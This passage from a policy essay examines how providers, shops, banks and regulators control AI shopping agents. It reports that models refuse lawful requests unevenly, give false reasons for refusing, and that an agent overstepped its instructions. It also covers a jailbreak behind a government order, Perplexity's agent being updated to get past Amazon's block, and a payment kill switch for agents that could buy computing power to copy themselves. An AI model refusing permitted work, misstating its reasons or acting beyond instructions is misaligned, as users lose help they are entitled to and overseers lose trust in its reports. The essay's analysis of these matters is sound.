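| Businesses that payment networks often restrict | Debt relief, cryptocurrency, bail bonds, timeshares, cruise tickets | Generally, under regulation |
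| Some digital goods | In-game currency, account boosts | Generally |

There are sensible reasons for much of this. OpenAI serves many countries and many teenagers, and a company that can't check a buyer's age has good reason not to list wine. OpenAI says it bans pepper spray because many places restrict it by law. The comic would fall under the ban on explicit sexual content, though a bookshop with a few racy novels might not.

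OpenAI's exclusion of businesses that payment networks often restrict is harder to defend. OpenAI cites the views of payment networks and financial partners, so caution that began with the card companies now limits what a shopping assistant will show. This reason was stronger when OpenAI was involved in the payment. It launched Instant Checkout in September 2025, starting with Etsy sellers (Fortune, 2025). Few merchants joined, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there* reports that OpenAI then handed transactions to its app partners. Shopify's customers now pay on the merchant's own store, according to OpenAI's *Shopping from Shopify merchants in ChatGPT*. A cruise company's own payment firm can judge the risk of disputed charges, yet OpenAI's policy still keeps the company's tickets out of ChatGPT's listings.

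OpenAI also reserves the right to remove listings or restrict merchants "for any reason", whereas Mastercard has to claim that a sale is illegal or might harm its brand. Because OpenAI needs no reason, it would seldom need a pretext, and a merchant who suspects a hidden motive may have no stated reason to disprove. Any user can report a product from a menu beside it, which would suit a campaign group with many members. OpenAI's advertising rules are stricter and also bar dating apps and sexual health products.

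### How Anthropic, Google and Meta differ

Anthropic's rules depend on how Claude reaches the shop. A payment tool needs written permission to enter Anthropic's directory, while Claude in the browser can buy from an ordinary shop if the user approves. Claude can't buy from the adult shop through the browser either, because Anthropic blocked that category of site.

In January 2026, Google launched an agent in Chrome that pauses for the user's confirmation before completing a purchase. Google's rules for merchant listings bar tobacco and weapons but allow alcohol where local law does. Meta's commerce policies, which it wrote for listings on Facebook and Instagram, bar adult products, alcohol, tobacco and weapons. A wine merchant could therefore list with Google where local law allows it, but not with OpenAI or Meta. All three would probably reject the explicit comic.

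Google's and Meta's lists come from advertising and online marketplaces. They cover what a shop may list, but not what an agent may buy from a site it finds itself. Confirmation rules don't cover that either, because they protect buyers from mistakes without limiting what buyers can choose.

### How often models refuse lawful requests

The closest test to the comic purchase is in *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026). It gave eight shopping agents, all using open-weight models that anyone can download, ten requests each for merchandise linked to Chinese politics or LGBTQ topics. The agents refused outright in seven of the 80 trials and searched the catalogue in 75. In 34 trials they steered the customer towards unrelated products. The shop deliberately stocked none of the requested items, so some of this steering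 was ordinary salesmanship. Ten requests per model are too few to rank the agents.

Larger studies test conversation, not purchases. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected more than 7.1 million responses from 21 open-weight models for *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of harmless requests worded to look dangerous. Models that refused more of these requests were no better at declining harmful ones, and the correlation was almost exactly zero. A provider therefore can't defend a high refusal rate simply by saying that safety requires it. Many of the models are small or old, so the range is weak evidence about current commercial agents.

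Refusal rates also vary with the group mentioned, the model and the topic. One model in that study, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) covers newer models, using prompts on political topics that included a biography of the user. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of these prompts, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 5.4% and GPT-6 Luna 2.4%. Two Llama models refused mostly on Gaza, Indigenous rights, abortion and Ukraine, and rarely on climate, healthcare or gun control.

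A fairer test of bias gives a model two versions of the same request with the sides swapped. *Poli-Bias* (2026) did this for international conflicts. Qwen3.5-122B, a Chinese model, fully refused one version but not the other in 18% of pairs, against 3.8% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and none for Google's Gemma-4-31B. Some uneven answers arose because a model rejected one version's premise, which need not mean that it favours a country. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) paired American political topics. GPT-5.5 gave a long list of faults when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam it declined a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique. GPT-5.5 also graded the main results, though the models' ranking held up with other graders.

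A model's refusals can change without notice. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social topics. Overall refusal rates were low, at 1.2% for GPT-5 and 3.9% for GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1's refusals of pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% in the second half of August 2025. In early September, as Texas passed a bill letting people sue distributors of abortion medication, GPT-5 went from refusing no abortion pages to refusing 20%. OpenAI had announced no change. The abortion increase comes from only two pages, and its timing may be a coincidence. When the researchers tested one abortion page 100 times on GPT-4.1, the model explicitly refused 88 times and never fully complied, so random variation is an unlikely explanation for its refusals of that page.

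The same study gives reason to distrust the explanations models give for refusing. Almost 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, yet the model had repeated longer articles more than 380 times. Nobody may have intended to deceive users, because a model produces explanations the same way it produces any other text, but the effect on the user is similar to that of a pretext. Sometimes a model replaced the text instead of refusing. When Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to repeat a passage about Taiwan, it wrote that the island was an inalienable part of China.

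Models also often decline to help people get around unjust rules. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) used a model to help write 1,290 requests, most of them for help in evading a rule that was plainly unjust, absurd or illegitimate. In one, a journalist faces censorship under an authoritarian government. Across 18 versions of models from seven families, 75.4% of responses gave no usable help. The rate was still 59.6% when the answer required no dangerous knowledge. Grok 4 helped most, in 58% of cases, but it also helped with a third of the requests to evade fair rules. The responses counted as unhelpful include those that only suggested a lawful alternative, such as a complaint, which a careful adviser might well do. Still, a Spanish reader who asks her agent how to reach a site caught in a match-day block could also be refused help.

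Explaining the reason for a request doesn't always prevent a refusal. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused harmless requests more often when the prompt invoked legal authority. Outsiders may also miss patterns in refusals, because bias audits often discard them before scoring the answers. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) put the refusals back and ran seven scoring methods on them. None detected that the model refused some groups' prompts more often than others'.

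### When the provider is liable

Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided, so a provider has a fair claim to protection if its agent repeats a shop's own description of a comic, but a much weaker one if the agent writes a false accusation against the shop. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, the members of Congress who wrote the section, have both said that it doesn't cover what generative AI produces. Defenders of wider protection answer that a model rearranges other people's material at a user's request, much as a search engine does when it writes a summary under a link.

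An agent's acts are further from publishing. If an agent orders 200 comics instead of two, the buyer's complaint is not about anyone's words. But a provider could invoke the section's protection for good-faith blocking when its agent refuses to fetch a comic. The provider may therefore face more legal risk when its agent acts than when it refuses.

Two early rulings on chatbots went against the companies that run them, though neither case involved an agent that bought something. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice from its website's chatbot, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son proceed, and treated the app as a product where her claims concerned defects in its design. The judge did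 not decide whether section 230 applied, because the company had relied on the First Amendment. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

*Cox v. Sony* would protect most providers from contributory liability for copyright infringement. A general-purpose agent has many lawful uses, so it isn't tailored to infringement, and a provider that doesn't promote it for piracy doesn't induce infringement. Under the majority's rule, this protection would apply even if the provider had a user's written request for a pirated comic. But a copyright owner could argue that the provider made the copy itself, because the agent ran on its servers. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that the customer who presses record on a remote video recorder makes the copy, not the cable company that runs the machine. It is less clear who makes the copy when an agent picks the source from a vague instruction.

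Vicarious liability may be the bigger risk, because a provider controls its agent much more closely than Cox controlled its subscribers, and a commission, unlike Cox's flat fee, links income to each sale. Mass Market Retailers reported a 4% fee on purchases through ChatGPT, which is 80 cents on a $20 comic. If a complaint cost $100 to handle, a 1% chance of one would cost an average of $1 per sale, more than the fee. OpenAI can pass on some of the cost because it requires app developers to cover third-party claims that arise from their apps. However, a small comic shop couldn't pay a large judgment, so OpenAI would recover little in the worst cases.

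In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was negligent. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so neither the buyer of 200 comics nor the shop that lost a sale could use it. The directive does give agent providers a reason to be careful about medicines and dangerous goods.

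The Digital Services Act does not fit agents well. Its exemption for hosts covers information that users supply. That could include a merchant's product feed but is unlikely to include an answer that the model writes. The Act also requires the largest search engines to assess risks to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. This duty would make a provider consider wrongful refusals as well as harmful answers, which the liability rules mostly do not. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU in 2025, well above the threshold of 45 million for the largest search engines. The Digital Markets Act can regulate virtual assistants, but its duties bind only companies that the European Commission has designated.

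### The withdrawal of two Claude models in June 2026

All these rules work through risk, but on 12 June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic a direct order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a letter citing national security that ordered the company to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

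Anthropic said it could be sure of complying only by disabling both models for everyone. An order about foreigners thus cut off American customers too, just as blocking a shared IP address cuts off unrelated websites. Fortune (2026) reported that other Claude models, including Opus 4.8, kept working. Users whose agents ran on Fable 5 had to switch to a weaker model or one from another company.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that this standard would stop nearly all new releases. But it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set by statute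 and based on technical facts.

This is Anthropic's account. The government's worry had some basis, because a model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and Anthropic itself conceded that someone would probably break its safeguards broadly one day. An official who waits for proof of harm may act too late. The order came while Anthropic was fighting the Defense Department over its supply-chain designation, which may make people suspect a pretext, but a different department issued the order and the timing alone doesn't show a link.

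According to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), the Commerce Department reviewed the concerns and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring access the next day, nearly three weeks after the order, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. It advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. A provider with such checks could obey a similar order without shutting out Americans, but it would first have to ask every user for proof of citizenship.

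## Which agents banks, card networks and websites let in

Even when a provider allows its agent to buy the comic, the shop or the shopper's bank may block the agent. They first have to detect it, which can be hard because an agent in a browser clicks the same buttons as a person.

### How a shop recognises an agent

A shop can look for signs that a visitor is an agent. Every browser sends its name and version when it asks for a page, though any program can send a false name. The shop can also check whether the request comes from a data centre and whether the visitor fills in forms faster than anyone can type. It may still mistake software that helps disabled people use websites for an agent, or an agent running in the shopper's own browser, on her home connection, for the shopper.

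A more reliable method needs the agent's cooperation. In October 2025, Visa published its Trusted Agent Protocol, which it developed with Cloudflare. The agent signs each request to a shop with a secret key, and the shop checks the signature against a public key that Visa lists in a directory. Each signature expires within minutes and covers the shop's address, so a thief who copies one can't use it at another shop.

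A valid signature shows who runs the agent, but not whether the agent will do what its user wants. Signatures also make Visa's directory important, because a shop may treat an unlisted agent as an unknown bot. Meta, which launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026, is developing a competing standard with the AI company Sierra, according to *‘You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026). The standard, nicknamed "Poppy", would cover how an agent identifies itself to a company and gets the customer's permission.

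### From registration to payment

The simplest way to let an agent pay is to give it a card number, which it could use at any shop for any amount up to the card's limit. The card networks want agents to use tokens instead, which are substitute numbers that only the network can match to the real card. Phone wallets already use them. Under Mastercard's Agent Pay programme, announced in April 2025, each token belongs to one agent as well as one card.

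Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which followed that September, adds a record of what the user agreed to, called a mandate. Its first partners included Mastercard and Ant International, the Singapore-based company behind the Alipay+ payment network, which is also working on know-your-agent checks. Taken together, the schemes would handle the comic roughly like this:

1. The provider registers its agent with the card network, which decides whether to admit it.
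2. The shopper links her card to the agent. Her bank confirms that it is really her, and the network issues a token for that card and that agent.
3. She sets limits, such as one comic for no more than $25, and signs them digitally. This is the first mandate.
4. The agent finds the comic, and the shop confirms the item and price. If the shopper is present, she signs for that exact order. If she isn't, the agent can go ahead only within the limits she signed.
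5. The agent gives the token to the shop, and the payment travels along the usual chain of processor, acquirer, network and issuer.
6. The network checks that the right agent used the token, and the issuer approves or refuses the charge.

This is much safer than sharing a card number. The shopper can cancel the token without replacing her card, and if the agent orders 200 comics, the mandate shows that she asked for one. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Mastercard wants agents to keep using the card the shopper chose, which preserves her payment preferences and rewards. Mastercard benefits too, because her purchases stay on its network.

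The same steps also create new points at which a payment can be refused. A network that removes an agent from its register stops that agent's token payments at every shop. Google's protocol also sends the network and the issuer a separate mandate stating that an agent took part and whether the user was present. A bank can use this to judge risk, but also to refuse a purchase it would have approved if the shopper had typed in her card number herself. A mandate also has to name a comic to settle a dispute over it, so somebody holds a signed record of what she reads.

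### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 over the Assistant, the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser, which shopped through users' password-protected Amazon accounts. The complaint alleged that the agent hid its identity and broke Amazon's terms of service. Amazon also said it had put up a technical barrier in August 2025, and that Perplexity had released an update to get past it within a day.

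In its case against Perplexity, Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law of 1986, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred Perplexity's agent from customers' accounts. The judge reasoned that the agent needed Amazon's permission even if the customer had given permission. The order was soon put on hold for the duration of the appeal, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). Perplexity argued that its agent did only what a person with a web browser does, and that Amazon was trying to stifle rivals.

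At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to Stockopedia. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit instead treated the agent as a tool and the user as the one who enters.

The court examined how the software works, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the user's computer to carry out. Perplexity's servers therefore never communicate directly with Amazon's. In an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. The anti-hacking law applies to "whoever"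 gains access without authorisation. The court read "whoever" as meaning a person, so the Assistant couldn't break the law. It also concluded that Perplexity probably hadn't broken it.

The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make criminals of ordinary people who use agents (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). This is a good reason for the result, though not necessarily the best one, because a shop's dislike of a customer's software is a poor basis for a criminal charge. Amazon's evidence of harm was also thin. It said the Assistant might not choose the best price or product, but that risk is for the shopper to weigh, and its security concerns did not persuade the court. The court wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

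Amazon asked the court to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the lower court because the appeal decided only whether Amazon was likely to win under these two laws.

### What Amazon can still do

The ruling depends on where the software runs. If an agent contacts Amazon from its provider's servers, a court could find that the provider itself gained access. The shopper would have made the same request and received the same comic, so the distinction is odd. It also gives providers conflicting incentives, because an agent on a foreign server avoids Spain's match-day blocks but may lose the protection that Perplexity won. The court also did not decide how to treat more autonomous agents.

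A footnote in the opinion also preserves Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service, so Amazon could close the account of a shopper who sends an agent, or sue her. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on the ruling alongside McCarthy, warns that if websites can enforce any condition they write, people will break terms they have never read. But he also acknowledges that Amazon had clearly said it didn't want these agents, and that a site under attack needs the power to keep unwanted software out.

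The ruling does not require Amazon to let Comet in. Amazon can try to detect and block the agent, or it can require signatures like those Visa's protocol uses and reject any from agents it doesn't want. If Perplexity disguised its agent to get through, Amazon might have a better claim in contract or tort than it had under the anti-hacking law.

Amazon has a real interest in knowing what is operating its customers' accounts, and a rule that agents must identify themselves would serve that interest. But it also sells advertisements that an agent may skip and has its own shopping assistant, so refusing every other agent would mostly protect its advertising and its assistant.

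### The banks close their doors

Banks have more at stake than shops because an agent that logs in with a customer's password may be able to do anything the customer can. In September 2026 a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*).

On 13 October Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, said the bank would not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or act on them. He said admitting them was too risky for clients and the bank: "You don't want rogue agents." Customers could still share their data through approved services. Within a week other large US banks had adopted much the same policy, letting outside agents see an account but not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*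 (2026).

Royal Bank of Canada (RBC), Canada's largest bank, followed on 27 October, telling customers that it was blocking personal AI agents from online banking because of fraud and consumer harm, according to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026). An internal memo also mentioned agents acting beyond customers' expectations and the legal risk to the bank, according to 凤凰网's *加拿大最大银行对AI下封禁令* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting. BMO, another large Canadian bank, told reporters that it didn't permit agents either. CIBC and TD were also blocking them by early November, according to MobileSyrup's *Canadian banks blocking AI agents amid security concerns* (2026).

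JPMorgan then extended its block from accounts to shopping. On 13 November the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the bank was stopping agents from buying things with credit card numbers that customers had given them. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). A shopper's agent could therefore be unable to buy the comic with her Chase card, even though she could still use the card to buy it herself.

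### Security or deposits?

Critics suspect that banks restrict agents to protect cheap deposits. The average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, while other accounts pay between 3.3% and 5%, according to figures from the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, reported in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). A $10,000 balance earns $10 a year at 0.1% and $400 at 4%. Most people don't bother to move their money, but an agent could do it automatically every month.

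JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined earnings. US lenders have also given grounds for the suspicion by telling regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more.

The security reason may still be valid. A bank that sees the right password from an unfamiliar computer can't easily tell a customer's agent from a thief. Agents also make mistakes. A *Washington Post* journalist found that OpenAI's Operator agent had spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for the required confirmation, and the same error with a bank transfer could cost far more. The evidence from bank accounts is weaker. Axios reported that some agents appeared to have exceeded their customers' instructions, but Reuters could not immediately verify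 this, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Hong also describes a criminal campaign in which AI agents helped steal more than 600,000 card records, but those agents worked for the attackers, so the case is weak evidence about the risks of a customer's own assistant.

JPMorgan's credit card block is the best evidence against the simple version of the critics' charge, because a credit card purchase takes nothing out of a deposit account. The bank earns a fee when customers use its card and loses that fee if an agent pays with a Citigroup card instead. Fraud is a better explanation. Suppose the bank keeps 30 cents from a $20 purchase. If it has to absorb the whole $20 when an agent buys the wrong thing, a 1.5% chance of that would erase its income from such purchases.

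Chase may also have a commercial motive. The payments company Stripe lets agents pay with a one-time virtual card, and its lead in AI shopping worries the card companies, according to Yang's *Stripe’s AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge*. Merchants complain that these virtual cards count as commercial cards and cost more to accept. On 7 December *The Information* reported that JPMorgan was in talks with technology companies to let their agents use Chase cards, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Talks With LLMs to Embed Cards in AI Agents* (2026). The talks fit both motives, because a card built into the agent can be safer than a number typed into a chat and also keeps Chase from losing the sale.

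Liability gives banks another reason for caution. Bank of America says it will keep its limits until it has worked out who pays when an agent authorises a payment that goes wrong. Under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, a customer who gives someone else her password generally bears any losses from that person's transfers until she tells the bank to stop them. Beliūnas (2026) argues in *Banks are locking out AI Agents* that customers who give agents access may therefore bear the losses. If so, banks face less risk than they suggest, but nobody knows how courts will apply a rule about people to software. PYMNTS reports in *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) that regulators are looking at whether banks' liability policies on agents are unfair.

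On this evidence, security is a genuine reason to restrict agents, but a total ban on agents that move money goes further than security requires. The German broker Scalable Capital lets AI assistants prepare trades for the customer to approve, but not make payments or withdraw money. A bank could similarly let an agent prepare a transfer and ask the customer to approve it on her phone. Bank of America says it wants a human to approve money leaving an account, and it is working with agent providers. If a bank lets agents prepare rent payments but not transfers to a rival bank that pays 4% interest, security won't explain the difference.

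### Denton's reversible switch

The banks acted separately and for their own reasons. Peter Denton, who works in the Bank of England's payments operations division, thinks public authorities could use the same control deliberately. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank's staff blog, he proposes using payment access as a "kill switch" for AI agents that behave dangerously. The views are his own, not the Bank's.

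Denton's argument starts from the difficulty of switching an agent off. Governments can watch the advanced chips that companies use to train large models, because few firms make them. Once a model is in use, its copies may run on many services in several countries, with no single way to shut them all down. Models also become more capable after training when they gain tools, which he calls "unhobbling", a term from the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Money is an especially powerful tool because an agent that can pay could hire people for tasks it can't do itself, or buy computing power to run more copies of itself.

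Denton applies Farrell and Newman's account of hubs to payments, where firms already screen their customers. He concludes that cutting an agent off from Visa, SWIFT or Stripe would stop it from acting at any meaningful scale. Cryptocurrency is a way around this, but an agent usually has to convert it to ordinary money to buy much, and the exchanges that do this are chokepoints too. He thinks enforcement doesn't have to be perfect as long as it creates enough friction.

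The switch would also be reversible, unlike destroying a model, so the authorities could restore access if fears about agents turned out to be exaggerated. Denton wants a two-tier system that limits only agents and leaves people's control over their own money unchanged.

| Possible rule | Use against a dangerous agent | Effect on the comic purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Register wallets that agents control | Shows who is responsible for it | The agent can't pay until its provider has registered it |
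| Control software connections to payment systems more tightly | Keeps unvetted agents out | Small providers may not qualify |
| Limit purposes or amounts | Stops it from buying large amounts of computing power | A ban on adult goods would stop the comic only when an agent buys it |
| Flag unusual payments for review | Draws attention early | Someone may hold the order and look at it |
| Prepare powers to deny service in high-risk situations | Stops its payments at once | May stop every agent's purchases, including hers |

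### Lawful purchases behind the same switch

Two tiers are hard to apply because most agent purchases are also human purchases. The shopper chose the comic and is paying for it, and the agent only places the order. Denton accepts that the boundary between human and agent activity will blur as people delegate more, but his system depends on that boundary.

If a bank tries to block agents' purchases but has to guess which ones they are, it will also block many made by people. Suppose agents make 500 of every 100,000 purchases, or 0.5%, which is about the most that Adyen's figures suggest. If a detector catches 95% of the agents' purchases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the bank would block 475 purchases by agents and 995 by people, so about two-thirds of the blocked purchases would be people's.

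Tokens avoid most of these errors, because an agent that uses one has already identified itself. A network could also suspend one faulty agent's tokens and leave the shopper's card working, instead of freezing her account. But this works only on agents whose providers have registered them. A criminal's agent would use a stolen card number and pretend to be a person, so the authorities would again have to guess which buyers are agents.

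Denton could fairly reply that the harm is small because someone whose agent is cut off can still buy the comic herself. That is true for most people today, but less so for a blind customer who relies on an agent because the shop's website doesn't work with her screen reader. It will also become less true for everyone else if they get used to delegating their shopping.

Reversible restrictions can also outlast the reason for them, as the German blocks on Russian media sites and the payment blockade of WikiLeaks did. Denton leaves open who would control the restrictions. He suggests that a central bank could handle risks to financial stability and consumer regulators could oversee registration, or that a new authority could do the whole job. The choice matters because an authority that can limit what agents buy could stop the comic even if no law banned its sale.

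## Whether agents and tool registries will become the preferred enforcement points

Denton wants payment firms to restrain agents, but an enforcer could also use agents to restrain people. A campaign to stop sales of the comic could ask agent providers to keep their agents from buying it and tool registries not to list the shop. The campaign would have little reason to do so if card networks, app stores, domain registries or hosts could stop sales more effectively.

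### Six properties compared

An enforcer cares first about how much an intermediary can do, which depends on three things. Concentration is how few firms the enforcer has to persuade, sight is how much those firms know about what the user is doing, and precision is how well they can block one activity without affecting others. The ratings below are judgements based on past cases, and someone else could reasonably set several of them a step higher or lower.

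| Intermediary | Concentration | Sight of what the user is doing | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card networks | High: a few networks reach almost every shop | Low: they see the shop and the amount | Low: a penalty puts a shop's whole account at risk |
| App stores | High: Apple and Google run the main ones | Medium: reviewers see the app, but not what people do in it | Medium: a store can remove one app in one country |
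| Domain registries | High: one company runs each ending | Low: they hold names, not pages | Low: they can only withdraw a whole domain |
| Hosts | Low: many firms compete | Medium: they store the site but rarely look through it | High: they can remove a single file |
| Tool registries | Mixed: many public lists, but few directories inside popular agents | Low: they see a listing, not the orders | Medium: they remove a tool with everything it sells |
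| Agent providers | High: two firms send most agent requests | High: they may hold the request in the user's own words | High: they can refuse one act by one user |

The other three properties are speed of reversal (how soon lawful activity can resume after a mistake), exposure to law or pressure, and ease of evasion.

| Intermediary | Speed of reversal | Exposure to law or pressure | Ease of going around |
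|---|---|---|---|
| Card networks | Slow: an entry on the list of terminated merchants lasts five years | High: bad publicity and a sheriff's letter have moved them | Low: few shops can manage without cards |
| App stores | Slow: Parler waited four months at Apple and 20 at Google | High: Apple removed 2,045 apps at governments' request in 2025 | Medium: easy on Android, hard on American iPhones |
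| Domain registries | Slow: a hip-hop blog waited a year for its name | Medium: courts can order them to act, and a few accept trusted notifiers | High: the owner can register another name |
| Hosts | Medium: a copyright counter-notice takes two to three weeks | Medium: notices work, but safe harbours protect hosts | High: the owner can load a copy elsewhere |
| Tool registries | Fast: a maintainer only has to change a status, though other lists may lag | High for curated directories: their terms allow removal for any reason | High: users who know the address can connect directly |
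| Agent providers | Fast: one change can reach every user overnight | High: a US order led Anthropic to withdraw two models | Medium: users can open a browser, until they come to rely on the agent |

Agent providers are the only group that rates high on concentration, sight and precision. A host can remove a single comic, but the shop can choose among many hosts. Tool registries are easy to pressure, but people can easily avoid them, so an enforcer could get a tool removed and change very little.

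A provider can lift a wrong refusal overnight, but it may not, because someone first has to notice the refusal and persuade the provider to look at it.

### What an agent offers an enforcer

A card network that handles a $20 payment to a bookshop can't tell whether the payment is for an erotic comic or a cookbook. The shopper's agent has that information because she told it what she wanted, so it could refuse to buy the comic and still buy the cookbook from the same shop.

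Precision is an advantage when the target is unlawful. If an agent provider refused to open pirate streams, unrelated sites would be unaffected, unlike with LaLiga's blocks in Spain. But precision also leaves the target with fewer allies. Cloudflare and a Spanish cybersecurity association went to court over LaLiga's blocks because other people's sites went down. If agents refused only the comic, its buyers might be the only people to object.

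A shop may not know that an agent has excluded it. FBT Gibbons, a law firm, describes a consumer who tells an agent to find the lowest prices for a weekly grocery list. The agent compares several shops, places the order and tells her afterwards. The winning shop receives the order but doesn't see the search or the comparison, and the excluded shops receive nothing. This would make agents useful to an enforcer who wants to avoid a public dispute.

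Complying would also cost a provider or directory very little. A directory earns almost nothing from a free listing, so even a small expected penalty outweighs the benefit of keeping it. Suppose a listing is worth $5 a year to the directory in goodwill, and a complaint about it could cost $10,000 in staff and legal time. The directory would save money by dropping the tool if it thought the chance of such a complaint was above one in 2,000 a year. An agent provider that earns 80 cents on the comic has only slightly more reason to resist.

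An enforcer who asks an agent or tool registry for a narrow refusal might get a broader one than it wanted, because banning a whole category takes less effort than judging each request. OpenAI, for example, bars cruise tickets from its shopping listings, though it could in principle review each cruise company.

### How few firms carry the requests

The security company HUMAN counts the requests that agents send to the websites it protects. Meta and OpenAI sent 89% of them in October 2026, according to *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026). Meta's personal agent, Muse, sent 59%, and three OpenAI products sent about 30%. An enforcer who persuaded both companies would reach most of this traffic.

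In August, an enforcer would have needed the cooperation of different companies than in October. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) reports that Perplexity's Comet browser accounted for 40.7% of agent requests in August, OpenAI for about 31% and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome for 22%. Muse did not exist until 8 September. An enforcer that had won over Perplexity and Anthropic during the summer would have covered 63% of agent requests in August and at most 11% in October.

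Comet's fall to 3.6% of agent traffic overstates the decline in its use. Total agent traffic grew about eightfold between August and October, which means Comet's own requests fell by only roughly 30%. HUMAN's data cover only its customers' sites, and Muse is available only in North America, so the shares elsewhere may be quite different.

Chatbots, which mostly answer questions, show a similar concentration with a different leader. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives that estimate for six services in September. ChatGPT's share of global users was lower, at 46.4% at the end of May, against 27.7% for Google's Gemini and 10.3% for Claude, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*. Someone who tries Gemini once and uses ChatGPT every day counts as a user of both. An enforcer would care more about sessions,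 because each session is a chance to refuse a request.

The best company to press therefore depends on what the enforcer wants to stop. It needs only OpenAI's cooperation to keep people from hearing about the comic, but it now needs both OpenAI's and Meta's to keep agents from visiting the shop.

A government's power over AI agents also depends on where the companies that make them are based. Sensor Tower (2026) found that ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in AI assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026. DeepSeek is Chinese, so American officials would have little power over it and Chinese officials a great deal.

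These positions are less secure than Visa's. Apptopia reported in its September edition that Microsoft's Copilot app had lost 84% of its daily US users between March and July, although Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) found that 86% of people use just one chatbot, which suggests loyalty. A shop that stops accepting Visa loses customers, which is a stronger deterrent than the history and habits a user loses by leaving an assistant.

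### How much a demand would stop

Suppose the providers that comply with a demand handle 80% of agent use, and 30% of the users they block find another route. The demand then stops 56% (0.8 × 0.7) of attempts to buy the comic through an agent.

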